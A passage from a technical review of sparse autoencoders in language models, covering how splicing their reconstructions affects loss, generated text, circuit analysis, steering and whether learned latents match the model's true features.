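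Two prompts illustrate this. The first states that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist, then ends with "Therefore, Mira is not completely". The original model continues with "silent". With a splice at layer 12 it continues with "!", and with a splice at layer 24 it continues with "silent" again, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. The second prompt has the same form and should end in "insoluble". The splice at layer 12 again produces "!". The splice at layer 24 produces "a", which is still wrong, although the KL divergence falls from 7.6 at layer 12 to 1.5.

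### Worse reconstruction or more amplification?

The early splices might do more harm because the early SAEs are worse, or because more layers remain to amplify their errors. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original activation and its reconstruction through the same few layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. The divergence after zero or one further layer reflects the local error, and its growth over additional layers reflects amplification.

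At layers 4 and 8, the reconstructions had a noticeable local error, which grew severely within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the divergence started lower but built up over more layers. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and stayed nearly flat. The later SAEs seem to have a smaller local error as well as less amplification, because the divergences would have started at similar levels if the number of remaining layers were the only difference.

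The initial error and its later growth are not perfectly separated. An activation in the middle of the model doesn't directly give a distribution over tokens, and a method that reads one out early may miss errors in directions that affect the output only after further processing. Some of the apparent growth could therefore be error that was already present but not measured. A splice at layer 30 also leaves only one layer in which the error could grow.

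The effect of a splice varies much less with depth in GPT-2. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested splices at six depths from layer 0 to layer 10, and their bounds on the model's loss were similar at all six. At layer 6, the splice lowered HellaSwag accuracy only from 34.3% to 33.3%, though accuracy had little room to fall because chance is 25%. GPT-2 has 12 layers and its SAEs have a different design, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

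### What the certificate certifies

The bounds come from what Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text that they calculate using the spliced model. With unlimited test data, the certificate is the sum of the spliced model's loss, the average gap between the two models' losses, and a penalty for test samples that need latents absent from an earlier calibration set. At layer 30 this is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 7.2 bits. They count a certificate as informative if it is below the 17.0 bits of uniform guessing, which is possible at layers 20 to 30 but not at layers 4 to 16, however much data they use. This standard is lenient. Although the gap counts twice, because the spliced model's loss already includes it, the certificate can still be informative with a gap of up to about 5.8 bits if the penalty for missing latents is negligible.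 A gap that large divides the typical smoothed probability of the right token by 57. The splice at layer 20 meets this standard even though the two models agree on the top token only 36% of the time.

### Do these figures apply to other autoencoders?

At layer 16, the middle of the model, the splice raised the smoothed loss by 5.4 bits, or 3.8 nats. Delisle and Tan's SAE for the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, raised the loss by about 0.09 nats. The choice of test text can't explain a 40-fold difference, so the cause must be the SAEs or how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used them.

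Smoothing shrinks every change in a token's loss, because half of the smoothed probability is the same before and after the splice, so it isn't the cause.

The sparsity rule is a more likely explanation. According to the appendix, the Llama SAEs normally keep 192 latents active, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the top 64 so that all the SAEs in the study would be equally sparse. Delisle and Tan's SAE also had 64 active latents, but it was trained with that number. An SAE trained with 192 spreads its reconstruction of an activation over all of them, so discarding two-thirds removes part of the reconstruction.

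Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal varied the number of latents at layer 30. The Llama certificate became informative after about 774,000 test samples with 16 latents, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. For GPT-2, going from 16 to 128 latents only reduced the required samples from 4,000 to 2,000. The rule for choosing the number of latents therefore matters a great deal for the Llama SAEs, although these sample sizes also depend on how many latents the calibration set covers. The study includes no result with the original 192 latents.

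The first token could matter too, because later predictions in Llama-3.1-8B depend on the massive activations at that position. The appendix doesn't mention whether the splice replaced the first token of each 32-token passage, or whether the activations were rescaled before encoding. If 64 latents can't reproduce the extreme length of the first token's activation vector, every later token that attends to it receives the wrong input. Running the same SAEs with 192 latents, once with the first token replaced and once with it left intact, would show how much the number of latents and the first token's replacement each contribute.

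Until someone does this, the figures for layers 4 to 16 are best read as the damage caused by using these SAEs in this way. The trend with depth also does not hold in every case. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the TopK SAEs that Zeng and colleagues trained did more damage at the last layer than at the first two.

### Inserting several autoencoders at once

Suppose splicing in the first SAE changes a later layer's activation from x to x − δ. A second SAE at that layer encodes x − δ and returns x − δ − ε₂, where ε₂ is its error on that input. The total error is δ + ε₂. The second SAE may remove part of δ if its latents can't represent that part. But it was trained on unaltered activations, so ε₂ may also be larger than usual.

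Chen and colleagues tested the effect of inserting several SAEs at once, using SAEs from *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 TopK-style SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE they used had 131,072 latents, about 50 of them active. With three SAEs inserted, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the model's total loss was 3.55 nats. With five, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, it was almost 10 nats, which they note is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. Uniform guessing would give 11.8 nats.

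With seven SAEs, one at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, the loss was 7.83 nats, lower than with five. The two sets share only layers 12 and 24, so the lower loss doesn't show that adding SAEs helped. Once a model's predictions are this poor, its loss probably depends more on how confidently it predicts the wrong tokens than on how much information is left.

Chen and colleagues then trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the model's weights, with all the SAEs in place. With three SAEs, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is lower than the loss with one SAE and no adapters. With seven, it fell from 7.83 to 2.78. The SAEs therefore still passed on enough information for good predictions, so much of the damage must have come from later layers processing the altered inputs poorly. However, the adapters change the model, so the SAEs are no longer spliced into the original.

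### Is the joint damage more than the sum?

If five splices each raised the loss by 0.1 nats and the increases added up, the total would be 0.5 nats. Chen and colleagues' results look far worse than that, but they don't report the damage from each SAE alone. Two studies that compared the joint damage with the sum of the individual effects found no strong general tendency for the joint damage to be greater.

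*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Replacing one MLP at a time raised the loss by an average of 0.13–0.19 nats, so replacing four would add 0.52–0.76 nats if the increases were additive. Replacing all four at once added 0.56–0.99 nats, only slightly more. The rest of the residual stream bypassed the transcoders, which probably limited how much their errors interacted.

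In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream with SAE reconstructions at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, both one layer at a time and jointly. With ordinary SAEs, the joint replacement did much less harm than the single-layer replacements added together, especially when the codes were sparse. This can happen when two SAEs lose the same feature, because the second can't remove information that is already gone.

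When several replacements are used together, the results also depend on what the later ones receive as input. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some sets of transcoders on clean inputs from the original model and others on inputs that already contained the earlier transcoders' errors. The best set trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.18 nats when tested on clean inputs, but sets trained this way raised it by 2.9–3.5 nats when errors could propagate. Training with propagating errors reduced that increase to as little as 0.32 nats, but those transcoders raised the loss by 1.6–2.2 nats on clean inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP separately. The loss increase from splicing in several SAEs or transcoders together is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which inputs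 they received.

### Residualized autoencoders

Poduval and colleagues' own method, from May 2026, tries to make SAEs at different layers work together. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried over from earlier layers, so separate SAEs learn to represent the same information repeatedly. A residualized SAE (ReSAE) learns only what is new at its layer:

1. Choose a set of layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the activation at each chosen layer from the activation at the previous one: x₂ ≈ A x₁ + c.
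2. Train the later SAE on the remainder, r = x₂ − A x₁ − c.
3. To reconstruct x₂, apply the map to the reconstruction of x₁ and add the SAE's reconstruction of r.

This keeps the first reconstruction's error out of the later SAE's input. If that error is ε, the layers in between turn it into roughly A ε. The activation that arrives is then x₂ − A ε, and the prediction from the first reconstruction is A x₁ − A ε + c. Subtracting the prediction from the activation cancels the error and leaves r, the same input as in training. The method therefore prevents the later SAE from making new errors on unfamiliar inputs, but A ε remains in the final reconstruction because step 3 adds it back.

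Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same size. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less variance at every level of sparsity (78–86%, against 82–90% for ordinary SAEs). But when every SAE received clean inputs, the model's loss was lower with ReSAEs. With 320 active latents, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.40 nats, compared with 2.26 for the original model. When errors could propagate, ordinary SAEs did better with very sparse codes, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents.

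In one experiment on Gemma-2-9B, four, five or seven SAEs were inserted between layers 2 and 26, each with 160 active latents. When errors could propagate from one SAE to the next, ReSAEs increased the loss by 0.74–1.09 nats, about half as much as ordinary SAEs (1.59–2.37). Even an increase of 0.74 nats roughly doubles perplexity. With clean inputs, ReSAEs added only 0.03–0.06 nats, but this figure makes the combination look better than it is. Each splice overwrites the entire residual stream, including the effects of earlier splices, so with clean inputs only the reconstruction at layer 26 affects the output.

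Some of the gain from ReSAEs may come from their larger budget of active latents. A ReSAE reconstruction at the seventh layer builds on the codes from all six layers before it, so it can use up to 1,120 active latents, while an ordinary SAE's reconstruction uses about 160. On Pythia, though, ordinary SAEs usually did better than ReSAEs in a test that removes a misleading attribute by deleting latents.

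### Why circuit studies keep error nodes and freeze attention

Researchers who trace a model's computation from latent to latent need SAEs or transcoders at many layers, and errors build up when many are used together. Marks and colleagues prevent this by adding the SAE error back at every site, as a node in the circuit. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the circuit less interpretable.

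Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders to form a *replacement model*. A latent in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). When run on its own, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. The largest version chose the same top token on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*.

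To analyse a particular prompt, researchers therefore fix the attention patterns and normalisation statistics at the values they had in the original model, then add an error correction at each layer. In the example with weights of 73% and 27%, the head would keep those weights even if its inputs changed. Researchers also freeze these values so that each latent's direct effect on a later latent's input is proportional to the earlier latent's value, which lets them draw the computation as a graph with a number on each connection.

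The resulting graph gives the right output for that prompt by construction, but it leaves out why the model attended where it did. The numbers on the connections describe the transcoders. Shi and colleagues note that these numbers describe the model only as far as the transcoders approximate its MLPs, and that the method doesn't translate any bound on the approximation error into a bound on the error in the connections.

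Reconstructing the MLP outputs more accurately won't necessarily make a replacement model behave more like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built replacements for Gemma 3 4B from a subset of the model's own neurons, followed by a trained linear map. These replacements had a lower KL divergence than transcoders despite a substantially higher FVU. Adding terms to the reconstruction reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence, so some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

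### What do the error nodes contribute?

Researchers studying the functional role of SAE errors later tested Gemma 2 2B on one of Marks and colleagues' tasks, using Gemma Scope SAEs. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their dataset averages at every layer except the last two. Only 13% of the model's performance on the task remained, measured against a baseline with every node averaged.

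They then tested whether the errors matter because later latents depend on them. When they restored about 25 important latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values, performance recovered to between 75% and 85%. They had first hoped that restoring a single latent for plural subjects would be enough, but it was not. So most of the damage on this task appears to pass through latents that the SAEs capture but whose values depend on information in earlier errors.

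The harm also accumulated across layers. Averaging the errors in a short run of early layers preserved at least 80% of performance, while averaging them at all eight layers from 11 to 18 preserved about 30%. A test that removes the error at only one or two layers could therefore miss most of the errors' combined effect.

The researchers suggest that the model may build some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE at any one layer doesn't detect the unfinished pieces. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs at all these layers happen to lack. Both explanations predict a recovery when the later latents are restored, so that test can't distinguish them. The researchers tried to find such distributed features by training a single dictionary across several layers, but many of its latents never fired and the result wasn't usable.

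## When does worse prediction become incoherent text?

Splice cost, KL divergence and top-1 agreement usually measure a model's predictions on text it didn't write. When the model generates its own text, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. Whether a splice makes the text incoherent therefore depends on both how often the model makes a mistake and what it does afterward.

### Teacher forcing and generation

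Researchers call scoring on existing text *teacher forcing*. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", and after "is" the spliced model gives "Lyon" a higher probability than "Paris". The loss rises at that position, but the model still makes its next prediction after "Paris", because the text supplies the correct word.

During generation, the model continues from its own words, even when they are wrong. If it has written "The capital of France is Lyon, which lies on the", then "Rhône" is a sensible next word, and the sentence ends up false but fluent. A worse mistake, such as a stray "!" in the middle of a sentence, leaves the model continuing from a passage that would rarely appear in ordinary text. The SAE also learned from ordinary text, so its error may be larger on such a passage, which makes another mistake more likely.

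A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the spliced model goes wrong on 1% of tokens while its text is coherent, and that once it has gone wrong, it returns to coherent text with probability r at each token. In the long run, the share of tokens in incoherent stretches is

0.01 / (0.01 + r)

Suppose a model running with the autoencoder has a 1% chance at each token of slipping into incoherent text, and a chance r at each later token of recovering. If r is 50%, about 2% of the text is incoherent, and a reader sees an occasional odd word. If r is 1%, half of the text is incoherent. A teacher-forced test can estimate the 1% chance of slipping but not r, because it replaces each mistake with the token from the original text before the next prediction.

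### When the text outgrows the autoencoder

A context can also become unfamiliar just because the text gets longer. Early public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small were trained on passages of 128 tokens. On web text, their squared error and number of active latents were normal up to about position 128 and then rose steeply. The loss added by splicing in their reconstructions followed the same pattern. The increases were largest in layers 1 to 4, while the SAE at the end of the network stayed normal until about position 200.

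Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, and these SAEs were never trained on the vectors for later positions. This is a good explanation at layer 0, where the SAE reconstructs little besides the token itself. It is less convincing in later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of them.

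The same SAEs showed opposite patterns across layers on two benchmarks, each tested with 1,000 questions. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and intact GPT-2 got 26.6% right. Splicing in SAEs at early layers hardly lowered this accuracy, while splicing them in at late layers lowered it appreciably. In the Children's Book Test, the model must fill in a missing noun after 20 sentences of context, and intact GPT-2 got 41.9% right. Early splices reduced this accuracy to about 0%, while late splices preserved roughly two-thirds of it. The difference in length is the most likely cause of the reversal, though the two tests also use different kinds of text.

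Both benchmarks score a single answer after an existing passage, so neither involves generation. But if a model with one of these early-layer SAEs started from a 100-token prompt, it would pass the SAE's training length after writing 28 tokens.

### How small differences add up

The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts therefore splits into one term per token. Write P for the original model, Q for the spliced one and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens:

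KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[KL(P(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

The average, E, is over beginnings that the original model wrote. If every term is 0.1 nats, the total for a text of 100 tokens is 10 nats. Delisle and Tan measured increases in loss from splicing of 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which suggests that 0.1 nats per term is realistic.

If the divergence is 10 nats, a typical text by the original model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less probable under the spliced model. Anyone who knew both models' probabilities could usually tell which model wrote a given text, but the spliced model's text isn't necessarily bad. If the original model's loss on its own writing averages 3 nats per token, its total loss on 100 tokens is 300 nats, compared with 310 for the spliced model on the same text.

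The formula also leaves out feedback from mistakes, because the original model generated all the prefixes. The reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), instead averages over prefixes that the spliced model generated. If one mistake leads to another, the terms of this divergence should grow along the text, so plotting them by position would test for feedback directly.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives another way to see the accumulation. In Llama-3-8B, the mildest of the splices at eight layers still changed the top token a third of the time. If 67% agreement applied independently at every position, the chance of ten identical tokens in a row would be

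0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%, and the two texts would share only two tokens, on average, before they differed. Even 99% agreement would give only a 37% chance of 100 identical tokens.

Independence is a rough assumption because models agree more on predictable tokens, such as those in the middle of a familiar phrase, and predictable tokens tend to occur together. If agreement were 94% in half of all passages and 40% in the other half, the average would still be 67%, but the chance that ten tokens in a row would match would be 27%.

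### Different text is not always worse text

Suppose the original model continues "She opened the door and" with "saw her brother", and the spliced model continues it with "found the room empty". Greedy agreement ends at the first new word and no later words match, but both continuations are fluent. An exact-match test would count the spliced model's continuation as a complete failure.

Text can be incoherent in several ways. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) produces examples by deliberately damaging clean text. Some changes are local, such as shuffling the words within a sentence or duplicating a sentence. Others leave every sentence grammatical but disrupt the meaning, for example by turning "opt out" into "opt in", changing the topic partway through, or joining two unrelated statements with "but".

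An SAE could cause any of these problems. Losing a feature for negation would probably lead to contradictions, and losing information about what the model has already written could lead to repetition. A single score for "coherence" would not distinguish between them.

### What happens when spliced models write

Few controlled comparisons exist of the same model's writing with and without a splice, and even fewer label the paired samples with the SAE's cosine similarity or splice cost. Many evaluations stop at teacher-forced loss, including *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, which recommends spliced loss as the main acceptance test. The "!" that Llama-3-8B produced in place of "silent" is a single next token, so it doesn't show how a longer continuation would read.

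Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Line of Sight*. They trained SAEs at five layers, from 8 to 24, of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open model that answers questions about images. The training data were 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, with five active on average. On held-out captions, loss recovered was fairly competitive with results from text-only models.

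They then tested the spliced model on three benchmarks of questions about images. Splicing at the image tokens alone lowered accuracy slightly. Splicing at every token reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model failed to give a coherent response, even though the SAE had a respectable teacher-forced score.

Rajaram and colleagues suspect a mismatch between training and test data, since the SAEs learned mostly from captions with simple instructions while the benchmarks use complex multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Five active latents is very few for a residual stream, and loss recovered can be high even when the splice damages the model badly. Testing the spliced model's writing on ordinary captions would separate the mismatch from the other two explanations.

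The mild result for image tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks. In another experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set the image tokens' activations to zero and used a language model to rate the coherence of the resulting descriptions. This was catastrophic in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12, because the model had already moved the image information into the text tokens. Even a useless reconstruction of the image tokens at layers 16 to 24 might therefore do little harm.

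EleutherAI got a more optimistic result for text. It tested an SAE on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, of which roughly 50 were active, and kept only some of the active ones. Keeping the strongest 20% gave a KL divergence of the same order as the full SAE. When it chose among the active latents at random instead, it needed most of them to get a similar result.

EleutherAI tested whether a language model could replace the SAE's encoder by guessing from written descriptions which latents were active. The model found fewer than half of them, but EleutherAI says this can be enough for "coherent" text because it found most of the strongest ones. When the guesses missed some of the strongest latents, KL exceeded 10 nats at a single prediction. However, EleutherAI measured only next-token scores on short existing passages and published no continuations, so its claim about coherence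 is a judgement based on those scores. It left benchmarking the spliced model to future work.

### Molecules that stay valid

Sampling from a spliced model doesn't always produce broken output. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer with 25 million parameters to write molecules as strings of characters. In this notation, parentheses enclose branches and matching digits close rings, so one unmatched symbol makes the whole string invalid. A program can check a string's validity exactly, but it can't check the coherence of English text that way.

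They trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream at each layer and generated new molecules with the reconstructions in place. Results for the smallest SAEs, which have four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, were:

| Layer | Splice cost | KL divergence | Valid molecules (%) | Distinct scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 99.7 | 5,895 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 99.4 | 5,908 |
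| 2 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 97.7 | 5,643 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.116 | 97.9 | 5,455 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.117 | 99.3 | 5,063 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 100 | 5,403 |

Without a splice, almost 100% of the molecules were valid. The test can detect damage, since removing one particular attention head cut validity to 25%, and removing a random head cut it to 90% on average. By this standard, all the splices did little damage. The increase in loss also didn't predict which splices did more damage: the splice at layer 4 raised the loss the most but produced more valid molecules than the one at layer 2.

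Layer 4 also shows that a model's predictions can diverge without its output becoming incoherent. The SAEs' training set contained about 40 tokens per molecule, so a KL divergence of 0.117 per token adds up to roughly 4.7 nats per molecule. That is a clear shift in the spliced model's distribution, yet 99.3% of its molecules were valid. The shift may have affected the variety of the output instead. Splicing at layer 4 yielded the fewest distinct scaffolds (the ring systems and links that form a molecule's core), and larger SAEs, which worsened prediction less at that layer, yielded more.

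Extending this result to chatbots would be risky. The strings are short and follow a small set of rules, and validity is closer to grammatical correctness than to making sense. Length alone could change the result. A validity of 97.7% over 40 tokens implies about one fatal error in every 1,700 tokens. If errors continued at that rate, a string of 1,000 tokens would be valid only 56% of the time. The experiment does show that splicing in an autoencoder can raise the model's loss by about 0.1 nats without causing collapse.

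### Ninety-nine percent accuracy and no reproduction

Research on token compression provides an analogy for how a model can fail at generation despite excellent accuracy under teacher forcing. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) studied a method that optimises one input vector until a frozen language model can reproduce a long passage from it. Researchers usually count the compression as successful when it reaches 99% accuracy under teacher forcing.

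At that level of accuracy, greedy decoding from the vector reproduced less than 1% of the passage in three Llama models. The few remaining errors were almost all in the first two tokens. Under teacher forcing, they affected only those two tokens, but in generation the model continued from a wrong beginning. In a second comparison, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per 1,568-token passage, but greedy decoding still reproduced only 40% on average. The results varied so widely that most passages must have been either nearly complete or almost entirely wrong.

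These figures measure exact reproduction, so a fluent but different passage would also fail. The benchmark results are more relevant to coherence. Tarasov and colleagues put a compressed vector in front of the original text and tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 62% to about 40%, still well above chance. But on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where the model had to generate its answers, accuracy fell to almost zero, and none of the answers was in a usable format. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

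To pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give it the highest probability of the four options, but to generate that answer, it has to make the right token more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, several times in a row. A spliced model could therefore keep much of its multiple-choice score and still be unable to write an answer. The comparison is imperfect because HellaSwag and MMLU test different things, and a vector optimised to force out one passage is a much stranger input than an SAE's reconstruction. It is a reason to test generation separately, but not enough to predict what an SAE will do.

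### How to score the text

Scoring generated text by its perplexity under an intact model can give a repetitive loop a better (lower) score than fluent text, because repetition is extremely predictable. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a loss of 3 nats per token the first time and 0.05 nats per token in each of nine repetitions. The average over all 100 tokens is 0.345 nats, a perplexity of 1.4, while fluent text with a steady loss of 3 nats per token has a perplexity of 20.

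In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards a topic by prompting, fine-tuning or editing activations. They generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each combination of model, method and topic. One model, pushed towards carrots, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency as rated by a large language model. Some fluent texts had high perplexity because their style was unusual.

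A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did better, with a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency. This ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It worked because these texts failed mainly by repeating words. But randomly chosen words would score almost perfectly, and swapping "opt out" for "opt in" would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio also falls naturally as a text gets longer, so it is only comparable between texts of equal length.

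Language-model judges can detect more kinds of failure, but they need checking. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency ratings on a three-point scale matched the judge's exactly in 85% of cases and differed by two points in only 1%. A study of SAEs would also benefit from giving the judge deliberately damaged text of the kinds listed earlier, to find out which failures it misses.

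Benchmarks are a useful additional check because their questions have right answers, but wrong answers and unreadable ones should count separately. A model that answers "B" when the correct answer is "C" has lost knowledge or reasoning, while one that answers with a string of punctuation has stopped writing coherently.

### A fair test

A good experiment would run the same model on the same prompts and change only what the later layers receive:

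| Run | Activations passed on | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x at every token | The model's normal writing |
| Error restored | x̂ + ε at every token | Whether the code works |
| Prompt-only splice | x̂ on the prompt, x on new tokens | Harm from altering how the model reads the prompt |
| Every-token splice | x̂ at every token | Total harm, including feedback |
| Noise | x plus a random vector as long as ε | Whether the SAE's error is worse than its size suggests |

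Restoring the error should reproduce the original text token for token, except where rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Any other difference points to a bug. The noise run should include covariance-matched noise as well as isotropic noise.

The runs should also use the same random seeds. To sample a token, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose slice of the probability range contains it. If two runs use the same number and have nearly the same probabilities, they usually pick the same token. With different numbers, even two runs of the intact model would soon diverge, which would obscure the effect of the splice.

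Longer texts are also more likely to include a collapse. If a model collapsed at a rate of one in 1,000 tokens, about 10% of 100-token texts would show it, compared with 63% of 1,000-token texts. Tests should first keep the prompts and continuations within the SAE's training length and then go beyond it, to separate failures caused by exceeding that length from other failures.

Swapping the models partway through generation could also test whether the spliced model's text deteriorates because the model is building on its own mistakes. After 200 tokens, the original model would continue the spliced model's text, and the spliced model would continue the original's. If the original model quickly returned to coherent writing, the damaged text alone wouldn't explain a continued collapse. If the spliced model continued the good text coherently for a while and then deteriorated, its own mistakes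 would be the likely cause.

### Why steering tools put the error back

SAEs are popular for *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a latent, so many people have seen fluent text from a model steered with an SAE. This text usually isn't evidence about reconstruction, because most steering methods keep the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

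Suppose a steering tool changes latent i from its value zᵢ to a chosen value c, and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction becomes x̂ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ. Adding the SAE error ε gives

x̂ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ + ε = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

The later layers receive the original activation plus a push along one direction. Without the error term ε, the model would write differently even before any steering, so the experimenter couldn't tell the latent's effect from the reconstruction's.

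Other tools skip the reconstruction and add a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do research with SAEs, uses this method. So does *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which adds five times the direction during generation. That paper uses a language model to rate how the steered text relates to the intended concept, so a high rating doesn't establish that the text is coherent either.

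In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), replacing an image generator's activations with SAE reconstructions caused only minor changes to the pictures. The experiments still added directions to the original activations, to keep even small reconstruction errors out of the results. The generator produced each image in one step, so it could not build on earlier mistakes the way a language model does.

Steering can damage a model's performance even when the autoencoder's reconstruction error is added back. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini with a latent that made it more likely to refuse dangerous requests, and restored the error before the next layer. Fixing the latent's activation at 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one test from 58% to 96%. But accuracy fell from 69% to 36% on MMLU and from 83%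 to 36% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model never refused a benchmark question, and the error had been restored, so neither refusals nor the reconstruction can explain the drops, which leaves the push along the latent's direction.

Varadi and colleagues steered their molecular model differently. They edited the latents and decoded the result into the residual stream, so both the edit and the reconstruction error affected the output. Strong steering sometimes lowered validity drastically, but reconstructions without an edit had kept it above 97%, so most of that drop probably came from the edit.

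## Do good scores show that the features are the ones the model uses?

An SAE's latents could differ from the model's features even if the SAE has low error, barely raises the model's loss when spliced in, and leaves the model's output fluent. These results depend only on the reconstruction x̂ and what the model does with it, and different sets of latents can add up to the same x̂.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

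Suppose a model stores two features in a plane, along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On one token their values are 4 and 5, so the activation is (4, 5). An SAE with those two directions reconstructs it exactly. So does an SAE with the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), because

1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 5)

The blended pair exactly reconstructs every activation in which neither feature is more than twice as large as the other. On these activations both SAEs have two active latents and no error, so variance explained, the loss added by splicing in the SAE, and generated text are identical. But the blended latents would mislead anyone who studied them. If the first feature rose from 4 to 7 and the second stayed at 5, the first latent would rise from 1 to 3 and the second would fall from 2 to 1, even though only one feature changed.

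A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't favour either pair, but an L1 penalty favours the wrong pair because its values have a smaller sum. With decoder directions scaled to length 1, the true latents have values of 4 and 5, a total of 9. The blended latents have values of √5 and 2√5, a total of about 6.7.

Tokens with only one active feature distinguish the true dictionary from the blended pair. The true dictionary needs one latent for (4, 0), but the blended pair would need a negative value, which most SAE designs don't allow. Sparsity can therefore identify features that often occur alone, but is much less able to identify features that usually occur together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly notes that reordering or rescaling an SAE's latents changes nothing of substance, but that within a group of latents that are active together, it can also be possible to choose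 different directions with approximately the same result.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues analyse this mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They find that a standard SAE recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse, but in general shrinks some features and loses others altogether.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them, each multiplied by a value around 1. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents each and a target of 20 active, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction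 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When every feature was active equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. It limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

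In real models, some features are far more common than others. In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about one token in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, so finding only those accounts for much of the variance. The 7–9% figure is therefore a less serious problem than it seems for someone interested in common features. This reasoning doesn't apply to the test where all features were equally frequent, in which the SAEs explained two-thirds of the variance with directions that matched almost no features.

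### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues tested on real models whether the usual scores would drop if an SAE could not learn properly. They trained three restricted versions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with the encoder directions. The third let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

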